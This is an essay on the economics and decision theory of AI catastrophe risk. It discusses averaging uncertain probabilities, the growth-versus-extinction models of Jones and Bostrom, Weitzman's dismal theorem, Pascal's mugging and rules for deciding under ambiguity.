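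They also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, which they promise to defend in a later essay. Their own argument undermines this claim, and a reader asked in the comments whether the same uncertainty doesn't apply to it. In the earlier formula, the claim is that p₁, the probability of catastrophe with the restriction, is higher than p₀, the probability without it. If we cannot estimate p₀ from past cases, theory or judgement, it is hard to see how we could use them to know that p₁ is higher. One can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, as a doctor may know that smoking makes an illness worse without knowing how likely the illness is. But that takes evidence about the effect itself, and there are no past restrictions on frontier AI to provide it.

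Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader accepted this, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

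## How much risk of catastrophe the benefits could justify

A government that decides by expected value has to assign a probability to catastrophe, even if it doubts the figure. It can then ask how high that probability could be before the benefits of advanced AI no longer justified the risk. Published answers range from below 2 percent to 97 percent.

### Averaging uncertain probabilities

Suppose a government's advisers find two probabilities of catastrophe equally credible, 0.1 percent and 20 percent. The ordinary mean is about 10 percent. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is about 1.4 percent.

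For a single decision based on expected value, the right way to average probabilities is the ordinary mean. Suppose there are two urns of 1,000 balls, one with a single black ball and the other with 200. A coin toss selects the urn, you draw one ball, and black means catastrophe. Your chance of drawing black is ½ × 0.001 + ½ × 0.2, or 10.05 percent, even though half the time you draw from an urn that is almost safe.

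Choosing the arithmetic or the geometric mean of the risk estimates can reverse a decision. The restriction in the earlier example gives up 10 units to halve the risk of losing 1,000. It is worth −9.5 units if the true risk is 0.1 percent and 90 if the risk is 20 percent. The average of those values is about 40, and using the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities gives the same result. Using the geometric mean gives −3, which would lead you to reject a restriction that is clearly worth having.

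The median has a similar fault. If a third adviser says 1 percent, the median of the three figures is 1 percent and the mean is 7 percent. The median would still be 1 percent if the most worried adviser said 90 percent instead of 20.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues the opposite, that "means are misleading" for this kind of problem. Bates, a health economist by background, asked 42 people how likely they thought each of six steps towards an AI catastrophe. The steps begin with strong incentives to build human-level AI and include AI becoming powerful enough to disempower humanity for good. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 percent. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random answer for each step and multiplied the six. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of them, because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. The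 geometric mean of the simulations was 1.6 percent, which Bates presents as the best estimate.

The simulations show how widely opinions vary, but they don't lower the probability. Each simulation picks its six answers independently, so the average of the products equals the product of the averages, and the mean is still about 18.7 percent. The whole drop to 1.6 percent comes from using a geometric mean.

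Bates took the method from research on why we see no aliens, where it makes more sense. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. We can't tell from that average how likely it is that any exist. In the AI case, the figures being averaged are already probabilities of catastrophe, so their average is the probability of catastrophe.

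The geometric mean is also oddly sensitive to very low estimates. If the optimistic adviser lowers their estimate from 0.1 percent to one in ten million, the geometric mean falls a hundredfold, to 0.014 percent. Yet the danger has hardly changed, since there is still an even chance that the risk is 20 percent.

Bates concedes that people can dispute whether 1.6 percent gives fair betting odds, and that most measures that were worthwhile before the essay still are. The essay is more persuasive when it recommends research into whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. A government that could find this out before acting should act differently in each case, while one that has to act first should use the mean.

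### Growth against extinction

The difference between 1.4 and 10 percent matters because some of the limits that economists have calculated lie between them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out several. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in an economics journal, imagines a planner who can adopt advanced AI or do without it for ever. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a one-off chance δ that everyone dies as soon as the planner adopts it. If U₀ is the total value of people's lives without AI, and U₁ the total with AI if all goes well, the planner should adopt AI when (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

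δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

To compare the two totals, the planner needs to know how much better life gets as people become richer. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and today's American consumption at 1. He values an extra year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption, so a year of life today is worth 6. How fast that value rises with consumption depends on the curvature of utility, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and a year of life at consumption c is worth 6 + ln c. When γ is 2, it is worth 7 − 1/c.

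Those formulas give similar values near today's consumption but diverge at much higher levels. If consumption rises tenfold, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 8.3 with logarithmic utility, and from 6 to 6.9 when γ is 2. Another tenfold rise adds a further 2.3 in the logarithmic case, but only 0.09 when γ is 2, where no amount of consumption can take the value past 7. Someone who already has 6 out of a possible 7 would be foolish to risk it for the rest unless the odds were very good.

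Jones weights later years less, with a discount of 1 percent a year and a death rate of another 1 percent, which together make 2 percent. When γ is 2, the totals are

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. With logarithmic utility, the totals are 350 and 550, and the limit is 36 percent. (Jones uses a γ of 1.01 instead of exactly 1 and gets 35 percent.) When γ is 3, the limit is 1.9 percent.

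A coin toss that would permanently double or halve a person's consumption illustrates what γ means. Someone with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) would be indifferent to the toss. Someone with a γ of 2 would give up 20 percent of their consumption to avoid it, and someone with a γ of 3 would give up 31 percent. Most people would probably give up something. Jones notes that much of economics uses values above 1, and he finds the results at 1 or below unappealing because a planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

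Jones gets a similar pattern from a simpler model, in which the planner can switch AI off again. Each year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. The planner should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk. With logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the cumulative risk reaches 33 percent. When γ is 2, it takes four and a half years and the cumulative risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the growth rate is only five times the risk. A year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption, so the planner should never switch AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up", so the 33 percent is no guide to how much risk anyone should accept, but the model does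 show that one percentage point of yearly risk can change the planner's best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

The simpler model also overstates the benefit of using AI by assuming that there is no growth without it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, assumes instead that the economy grows 2 percent a year after the planner switches AI off. In one of his cases, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer uses AI at all.

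In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner found the same dependence on curvature with a different model. They report that when γ is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or below, the planner should tolerate far more risk, and the amount depends heavily on the growth rate.

So far AI has only made people richer. If it also keeps them alive, the limits change a great deal, as these results from Jones show:

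| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a γ of 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters much more than infinite wealth, because there is a ceiling on how much extra consumption can improve a year, and that ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the combined rate at which the planner discounts the future from 2 to 1.5 percent, which increases the total of discounted years of life by a third. A planner who placed no value on further consumption would accept a risk of up to 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25 percent, for the extra years alone, so the limits in that column stay above 25 percent even when γ is high. Anyone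 who defends a risk of 10 or 20 percent on these grounds is therefore relying on medical gains. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and they should be able to say why they expect AI to do that.

### What a lower risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. American agencies that write safety rules value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US annual output per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies somewhere in the next 10 to 20 years, it would be worth spending very roughly 5 to 10 percent of income each year, provided the spending removes the risk.

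The same figure can go into the formula for judging a restriction, (p₀ − p₁) × L − C. If we count only people alive today, L is $10 million per person. A restriction that lowers the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is worth having if its total cost, including delayed benefits, is less than $10,000 per person.

Jones compares the AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans cut back so much on travel, work and shopping that the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be reasonable. He admits that the analogy has many limits and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 were protecting themselves, but someone who pays for AI safety research gets only a tiny share of the protection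 it provides, so few people will pay unless a government makes everyone contribute.

Willingness to pay is only half of the calculation, because the money also has to work. In Jones's central case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over the next ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Once he allows for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger comes, he values the remaining life of an average American at about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Call this W. If T is the number of years available, and ξ (xi) the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, then any spending at all is worthwhile only if, approximately,

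ξ × T × W > 1.

In the central case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best policy is to spend nothing if the money is only a fifth as effective, which reduces the product to 0.6, or if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and wide ranges for the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend each year was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and nothing in 33 percent. The average was 8.1 percent. The best amount was rarely between nothing and 1 percent, so the result depends mostly on whether spending reduces the risk at all.

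But the 65 percent is the share of Jones's chosen combinations of assumptions in which such spending would be worthwhile, not the probability that it would be. In those combinations, he spread ξ evenly from 0 to 99 percent. If safety researchers could not make good use of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of that range is too optimistic. Someone who believes this can accept every figure about the value of life and still reject the conclusion.

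### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting far higher risks. He rejects other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, arguing that someone who declines to play roulette goes home safe, while people who decline superintelligence will all die anyway, most of them of age and disease. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will certainly die soon without it.

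He turns this into a go/no-go test. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in each case. Launching at once, as opposed to never, raises the expected quality-adjusted length of life of people now alive if the risk that it kills everyone is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so m₀ is 1/40. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years and m₁ would be 1/1,400. With no change in the quality of life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if superintelligence also made life twice as good.

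The test's arithmetic is sound, but it compares launching now only with never launching. A patient whose surgeon is getting better every month would consider waiting, because a 90 percent risk today might fall to 10 percent in a few years. Many of Bostrom's other models, which address how long to wait, recommend some delay. He does not claim that his analysis by itself supports any particular policy.

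The surgery comparison fits each individual better than it fits humanity. Like the patient, each person is dying, but humanity as a whole is not, at least not of old age. A patient's children also live on if the operation fails, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too.

### Objections

Sceptics can point out that a life expectancy of 1,400 years is at least as speculative as extinction by AI. That is true, but it doesn't allow anyone to leave the benefit out. Someone who averages over uncertain risks has to average over uncertain benefits as well. Suppose that if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, there is a probability s that it extends life to 1,400 years, and that otherwise people live as long as they would have anyway. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk x satisfies

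(1 − x) × (1,400s + 40(1 − s)) > 40.

If s is 10 percent, the threshold is still 77 percent, and if s is 1 percent, it is 25 percent. A sceptic who finds these thresholds absurd is objecting to letting a small chance of an enormous gain decide the matter, and that objection also applies to small chances of enormous losses.

Under Jones's assumptions, doubt about the medical benefits matters more. When γ is 2, the limit is 29 percent if AI is certain to halve the death rate, 19 percent if there is an even chance that it will, and 8 percent if the chance is one in ten. Jones also mentions at the start of his paper that the AI that could transform living standards is the AI most likely to be dangerous. Someone who expects the technology to disappoint should therefore lower their estimates of both the benefits and the risk.

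The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even one who would be better off, and no AI company has asked eight billion people whether they accept the risk. A defender of AI could answer that nobody has asked dying people whether they agree to go without AI that might save them. But we usually think killing people is worse than failing to save them, and a company that causes a catastrophe has killed people. Governments also impose some risks on everyone, for example when they build roads, but voters can remove a government. The consent objection is therefore more a reason why a company should not be the one to apply the risk threshold than a reason to change the threshold.

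How much risk a person should accept depends on how long they would otherwise live and how well off they are. If superintelligence adds 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, but a child with 70 years left should accept only up to 22 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. Jones's simpler model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, a planner acting for people who consume half the American average should run AI for about 11 years, while a planner acting for people who consume twice the average should never start.

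This argument works only if the poor receive the benefits. Extinction would kill everyone, but a new treatment can remain expensive for decades, and the profits go first to whoever owns the AI. For a person who never gets the treatment or any other benefit, the acceptable risk is zero. Bostrom sets aside the question of who benefits, apart from the effects of timing. Until someone answers it, helping the poor is a doubtful reason to hurry.

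### Counting people who don't yet exist

Bostrom's test includes only people alive now, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. Including them can change the result completely. Suppose that, unless superintelligence kills everyone, people not yet born will live a total of F years for each person alive today. This is roughly what happens if humanity lasts F more years at its present size. If F is the same with or without superintelligence, launching is better than never launching when

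(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F, or x < 1,360/(1,400 + F).

When F is zero, the threshold is Bostrom's 97 percent. It falls to 12 percent if humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, and to 0.14 percent if it would last a million years.

One reply is that people who never exist miss nothing, so only those already alive have a claim on us. Many people find this plausible when a couple decides not to have a child. The view is harder to accept when it implies that the end of humanity would be no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

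Someone who counts future people can also accept a large risk, if those people would benefit too. Jones counts them at a discount, and also tries giving the future more weight. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, this lowers the limit from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, since there is more to lose, but raises it from 30 percent to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. Part of the reason for the rise is that he holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In an example where the same number of people are born every year instead, and AI doubles each person's lifespan, the limit is 50 percent.

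These results depend on AI being available now or never. If a later generation could build it more safely, nearly all future people would still get their longer lives, and waiting would mainly harm those who died in the meantime. Bostrom notes that from the impersonal point of view, which includes possible future people, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

Spending on safety is less affected by this dispute. Safety spending is 15.8 percent of GDP in Jones's central case, which gives no weight to future generations, and counting one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5 percent. Someone who cares only about people now alive and someone who cares about all who might ever live can both support a large safety budget if they think it would work.

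### Which assumption matters most

Jones's 4.9 percent and Bostrom's 97 percent look like a disagreement about AI. In fact they come from different assumptions about lifespan, discounting and population, and applying the two formulas to some intermediate cases shows how much each assumption matters:

| Starting point | Change | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | none | 4.9% |
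| | infinite consumption | 7.1% |
| | logarithmic utility | 36% |
| | life expectancy of 1,400 years | 50% |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years, equal quality of life | none | 97% |
| | future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| | only 20 extra years of life | 33% |
| | 10,000 years of future people | 12% |
| | a million years of future people | 0.14% |

When γ is 2, it hardly matters whether AI makes people five times richer or infinitely rich. How much longer it lets them live matters far more. The discount rate also matters far more, because most of the gain in Bostrom's test is centuries away and is worth almost nothing when discounted at 3 percent a year.

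Counting future people whose existence doesn't depend on AI changes the threshold most, lowering it about 700-fold if humanity would otherwise last a million years. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how long humanity could expect to last without superintelligence, which is as hard to estimate as anything about AI. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers give humanity a 1 percent chance of ending each year, its expected future is about 100 years, and the threshold goes back up to 91 percent.

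## Very large losses and very small probabilities

Counting future people can make the loss from a catastrophe almost arbitrarily large. Expected value can handle that as long as probabilities fall fast enough as losses grow. Suppose a disaster with a loss of 10 units has a probability of 1 in 10, one with a loss of 100 units has a probability of 1 in 100, and so on without end. Each adds 1 unit to the expected loss, so the total grows forever and there is no finite figure to compare with the cost of prevention. If each disaster were instead a hundred times rarer than the one before, they would add 1, then 0.1, then 0.01, and so on, and the total would stay below 1.2.

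### The dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that climate change may be a danger of the first kind. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, combines a claim about what people can learn from limited data with a claim about how bad extreme poverty is.

Suppose that future changes in consumption follow a bell curve whose average you know. If you also know the curve's width, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If you have to estimate the width from ten observations, the chance of a result at least five estimated standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3,700, because the true curve may be wider than your estimate. More observations shrink the difference, but no finite number removes it, and the ratio between the two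 probabilities grows without limit as the results become more extreme. The curve with the known width has a *thin tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls exponentially or faster, while the one based on an estimated width has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability falls more slowly.

Two probability distributions can give similar chances of ordinary outcomes but very different chances of extreme ones. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution to the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4 percent with the fat tail and 0.00007 percent with the thin one, which is 20,000 times smaller.

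The second half of the theorem concerns utility. When γ, the curvature of utility, is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1 percent. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit. With a fat tail, it rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem means society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger slightly.

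The MIT economist Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, finds that conclusion neither useful nor credible. He agrees that a unit of consumption becomes very valuable to people who are close to starving, but "very large" is not infinite. In his simple model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and both a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. If the value of an extra unit stops rising once consumption has fallen by a certain amount, his formulas give these results for a γ of 2, where 1 is the value without warming:

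| Loss of consumption at which the value stops rising | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 9 | 11 |
| 91% | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 63 | 13 |
| 99.9% | 298 | 13 |
| no limit | infinite | 13 |

The fat tail makes no difference to the result, or even lowers it, when the cap is low. When the cap is high, the result depends mostly on where the cap is set, and nobody has observed a society that lost 99.9 percent of its consumption.

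Weitzman had put a cap in his own model and did not think it solved the problem. His cap depends on a number λ (lambda), the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end. When γ is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

For one person's life, he took λ to be roughly 100. Removing a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe is worth a third of all consumption if λ is also 100 for civilisation, and 83 percent if λ is 1,000. He knew of no way to measure λ for a civilisation, so although the cap makes the answer finite instead of infinite, that answer rests on a guess.

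### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, thought the theorem required very special conditions. He thought one of them, that zero consumption is infinitely bad, made no sense. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. A society that considered zero consumption infinitely bad would pay this however small the probability of an impact, even if it was 1 divided by a number with a million zeros.

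Even with those preferences, a fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite. Suppose that each time the surviving share of consumption halves, the probability falls by a factor of 2ᵏ. If γ is above 1, each halving also multiplies the loss of utility by a factor approaching 2^(γ − 1). The expected loss is infinite only if the losses grow at least as fast as the probabilities fall, which requires γ to be at least 1 + k. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all the large falls and 2.4 for those above 70 percent. Even in the second case, γ would have to be at least 3.4, which is more than economists usually assume. The threshold is lower for Weitzman's own measure, the value of an extra unit of consumption, which becomes infinite once γ reaches k. The falls in Nordhaus's data also happened to single countries,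 which could still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, so they are weak evidence about a collapse everywhere at once.

Nordhaus's most useful point for policy is that an infinite expected loss would not by itself justify any particular measure. If nobody can stop the worst asteroids, they would do the same enormous damage with or without an asteroid defence, and that damage is therefore no reason to build one.

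Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) answered that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his climate model, so if the function can't be trusted in extreme cases, neither can Nordhaus's advice about them. Both men seem to be right. The infinity comes from a mathematical form that nobody has to accept, but replacing that form doesn't determine how much to spend.

The proof does not carry over to AI. It starts from measurements, however few, of something whose spread one can estimate. Nobody has a series of AI catastrophes of different sizes, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can even list the possible ones. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide is unlikely to warm the planet by more than about 12°C, but there is no similar record for estimating the limits of what AI could do, so his argument offers less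 reassurance about AI. Weitzman named "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers his theorem might cover, although his intuition was that climate change was more serious.

Extinction by AI is a simpler case in one respect, because the loss to people now alive can't grow once everyone is dead. That loss is finite, so the expected loss is the probability of extinction times that amount. The problem of unlimited losses returns only when the calculation includes future people without any limit on their number.

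### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers met the same difficulty long before economists did. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a reasonable person should bet on the existence of God. A believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only some worldly pleasures if not. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs the finite loss. A common objection is that there might be a different god who rewards only unbelievers. Both choices then have infinite expected value, so expected value can't rank them even if one god is far more likely to exist than the other.

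*Pascal's mugging*, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom later turned into a dialogue, involves only finite payoffs. An unarmed stranger asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you tomorrow. You put the chance that this is true at one in a trillion. The stranger then promises benefits worth a thousand trillion dollars to you, which makes the expected gain $1,000. If the larger promise makes you more doubtful, the stranger can make an even larger one. If you maximize expected value, you can consistently refuse only if your credence falls at least as fast as the promises grow, and it's hard to say why it should, since anyone can promise a larger amount.

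*Fanaticism* is the view that a large enough prize outweighs any probability, however small. A serious argument for it begins with a simple exchange. Suppose you could save a million lives for certain. You would probably prefer a 99 percent chance of saving ten million. Each further exchange again multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. If every exchange is an improvement, the whole series should be one too. But after 2,000 exchanges, you have given up the certainty of saving a million lives for a chance of about two in a billion of saving an unimaginable number. Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to refuse one of the exchanges along the way, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off.

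### Two ways out

Bounded utility puts a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be, so a mugger cannot add much value by promising ever more lives. But the ceiling also makes people too cautious about plausible gains. Suppose the value of saving N lives is N/(N + 100 billion), which can never exceed 1. Saving a trillion lives is worth 0.909, and saving a thousand times as many is worth 0.9999. Someone who uses this scale would choose saving a trillion for certain over a 90 percent chance of saving a thousand trillion. If the ceiling applies to everyone who has ever lived, the value of saving lives today also depends on how many people lived in ancient Egypt. Someone still has to choose the ceiling, which is the same difficulty Weitzman has with λ.

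The other proposal is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because he thought such a man ignored that risk. A threshold lets people refuse the mugger, but its effect depends on how they divide up the risks. If a thousand independent dangers each have a probability of 1 in 20,000, there is almost a 5 percent chance that at least one of them happens, but someone who applies the threshold to each danger separately ignores them all.

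Weitzman objects to thresholds for another reason. A small, imprecise probability is not zero, and in his model, the less people know about the tail, the more it matters. A threshold can also be far too high. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that climate scientists call anything below 5 percent "extremely unlikely", although most risks people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in a given year, are also below 5 percent.

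### Whether the case for restricting AI is a mugging

Most people who worry about AI do not rely on a tiny probability. Even the median superforecaster estimate from the 2022 tournament, a 0.38 percent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, is 38 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Spread over 78 years, however, it falls below the threshold, at about 1 in 20,000 a year. Someone who wants to ignore small probabilities therefore has to say what period they cover. For a danger that can happen only once, the whole period seems the better choice.

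A critic can reply that people say 1 percent when they don't want to say zero. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. They also quote Bostrom's advice that an estimate should allow for errors in the reasoning behind it. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is then about 0.1 percent, a thousand times higher than the argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of adjustment but note that no model can supply the 1 percent chance of error, so the result is a guess.

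The same adjustment makes it hard to give the mugger's promise a probability near zero, so the adjustment can't distinguish AI from a mugging. A better distinction is that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build AI systems, and researchers can test whether those systems deceive people or resist control, whereas nothing comparable supports the mugger's claim to have magical powers.

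Individual measures are harder to defend, because one measure may change the total risk very little. Suppose a $100 million research programme lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten million. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $1 to each American, or about $340 million to the whole country, which is more than the programme costs. If the programme lowers the probability by only one in a billion, the reduction is worth $3.4 million. The calculation includes only people now alive, so the benefit of a small enough reduction is less than the programme's cost.

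Spending money on a one-in-ten-million effect is not necessarily giving in to the mugger, since many ordinary efforts consist of small contributions. Ten thousand such programmes whose effects add up would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Buffon's threshold would rule out each programme separately but allow the package, which seems a fault in the threshold. A more serious objection, which is a milder form of the second-god objection, is that the programme may not lower the risk at all, since its results might also help laboratories build more dangerous systems. If it is 51 percent likely to lower the risk by one in ten million and 49 percent likely to raise it by the same amount, its expected value falls from $340 million to $6.8 million.

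Arguments that count all possible future lives are much closer to Pascal's mugging. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people are still to come. Bostrom used this figure in 2013, along with far larger ones for futures in which people settle space. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation, at $10 each. If a life is worth $10 million, the programme would break even by lowering the risk by one in a quadrillion. Nobody could know whether it lowered the risk by that much or raised it by that much. People who want faster development can make the same argument, because AI might lower the risk of extinction from nuclear war or disease by a quadrillionth more than it adds to the risk in other ways.

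The number of future lives is also extremely uncertain. If other dangers limit humanity's expected future to 100 years, about ten billion lives are at stake at today's population, and lowering the risk from AI by one in a billion saves about ten lives in expectation instead of ten million. But if there is even a 1 percent chance that humanity escapes those dangers and lasts a billion years, the expected number of future lives rises to about 10¹⁴, and the same reduction saves 100,000. The expected number depends almost entirely on the most favourable scenario, much as an expected loss depends on the worst scenario when the distribution has a fat tail.

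Supporters can argue for a major restriction without any of these figures. If the restriction lowers the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves about eight million people now alive, in expectation. A regulator can leave future people out of the calculation and check whether the restriction is still worth its cost. If it isn't, its supporters need good evidence that it lowers the risk at all, because multiplying by 10¹⁶ also magnifies the harm if it raises the risk instead.

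## Decision rules for when no single probability can be trusted

A regulator who distrusts every published probability of catastrophe still has to choose a policy. Decision theorists have developed rules for this situation, some of which use a range of probabilities and some none at all. An example with invented payoffs shows how they differ. A government can let frontier AI develop at full speed, pace it or halt it, and the AI will turn out to be either safe or dangerous:

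| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 400 | −1,000 |
| Paced | 350 | −300 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Payoffs are gains or losses relative to halting, which counts as zero. Pacing gives up only 50 units if AI is safe, because most of the benefits still arrive, only later, and it prevents 70 percent of the loss if AI is dangerous. These figures are illustrative, and the same rules can lead to different choices with other payoffs.

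### Four rules

If p is the probability of danger, the expected value is 400 − 1,400p for full speed, 350 − 650p for pacing and 0 for halting. Full speed is best if p is below 50/750, or 6.7 percent. Pacing is best from there up to 350/650, or about 54 percent, and halting is best above that. The government only needs to know which of these ranges p falls in, but the published estimates don't settle that. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, full speed is best at the median estimate of 5 percent, while pacing is best at the mean of 16.2 percent.

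A government that follows maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000 for full speed, −300 for pacing and 0 for halting, so the government halts. It would still halt if safe AI at full speed were worth 400,000 instead of 400, because only the worst outcomes count.

*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice available in each case. If AI is safe, the best choice is full speed, and the regret is 0 for full speed, 50 for pacing and 400 for halting. If AI is dangerous, the best choice is halting, and the regret is 1,000 for full speed, 300 for pacing and 0 for halting. The largest regret is therefore 1,000 for full speed, 300 for pacing and 400 for halting, so the government chooses pacing. The result depends on how well pacing works. If it prevented only 55 percent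 of the loss, its largest regret would be 450, and the government would choose halting.

Under minimax regret, adding an option the government would never adopt can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme worth 1,500 if AI is safe and −5,000 if it is dangerous. Its largest regret is 5,000, so the government rejects it. But the best payoff from safe AI is now 1,500, so the largest regret is 1,100 for full speed, 1,150 for pacing and 1,500 for halting, and the government switches from pacing to full speed. Defenders of the rule can answer that what people regret does depend on what they could have had, but a minister would have trouble explaining the switch to voters.

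The remaining rule uses a set of probabilities. Suppose the government's advisers agree only that the probability of danger is between 1 and 30 percent. The government finds each option's lowest expected value in that range, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest values are −20 for full speed, 155 for pacing and 0 for halting, so it chooses pacing. If the range were 1 to 5 percent, it would choose full speed, and if the range were 1 to 60 percent, it would halt. With a range of 0 to 100 percent, the rule is the same as maximin. In this example only the top of the range matters, so advisers who want a halt have a reason to argue for a wide range.

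### Ambiguity aversion

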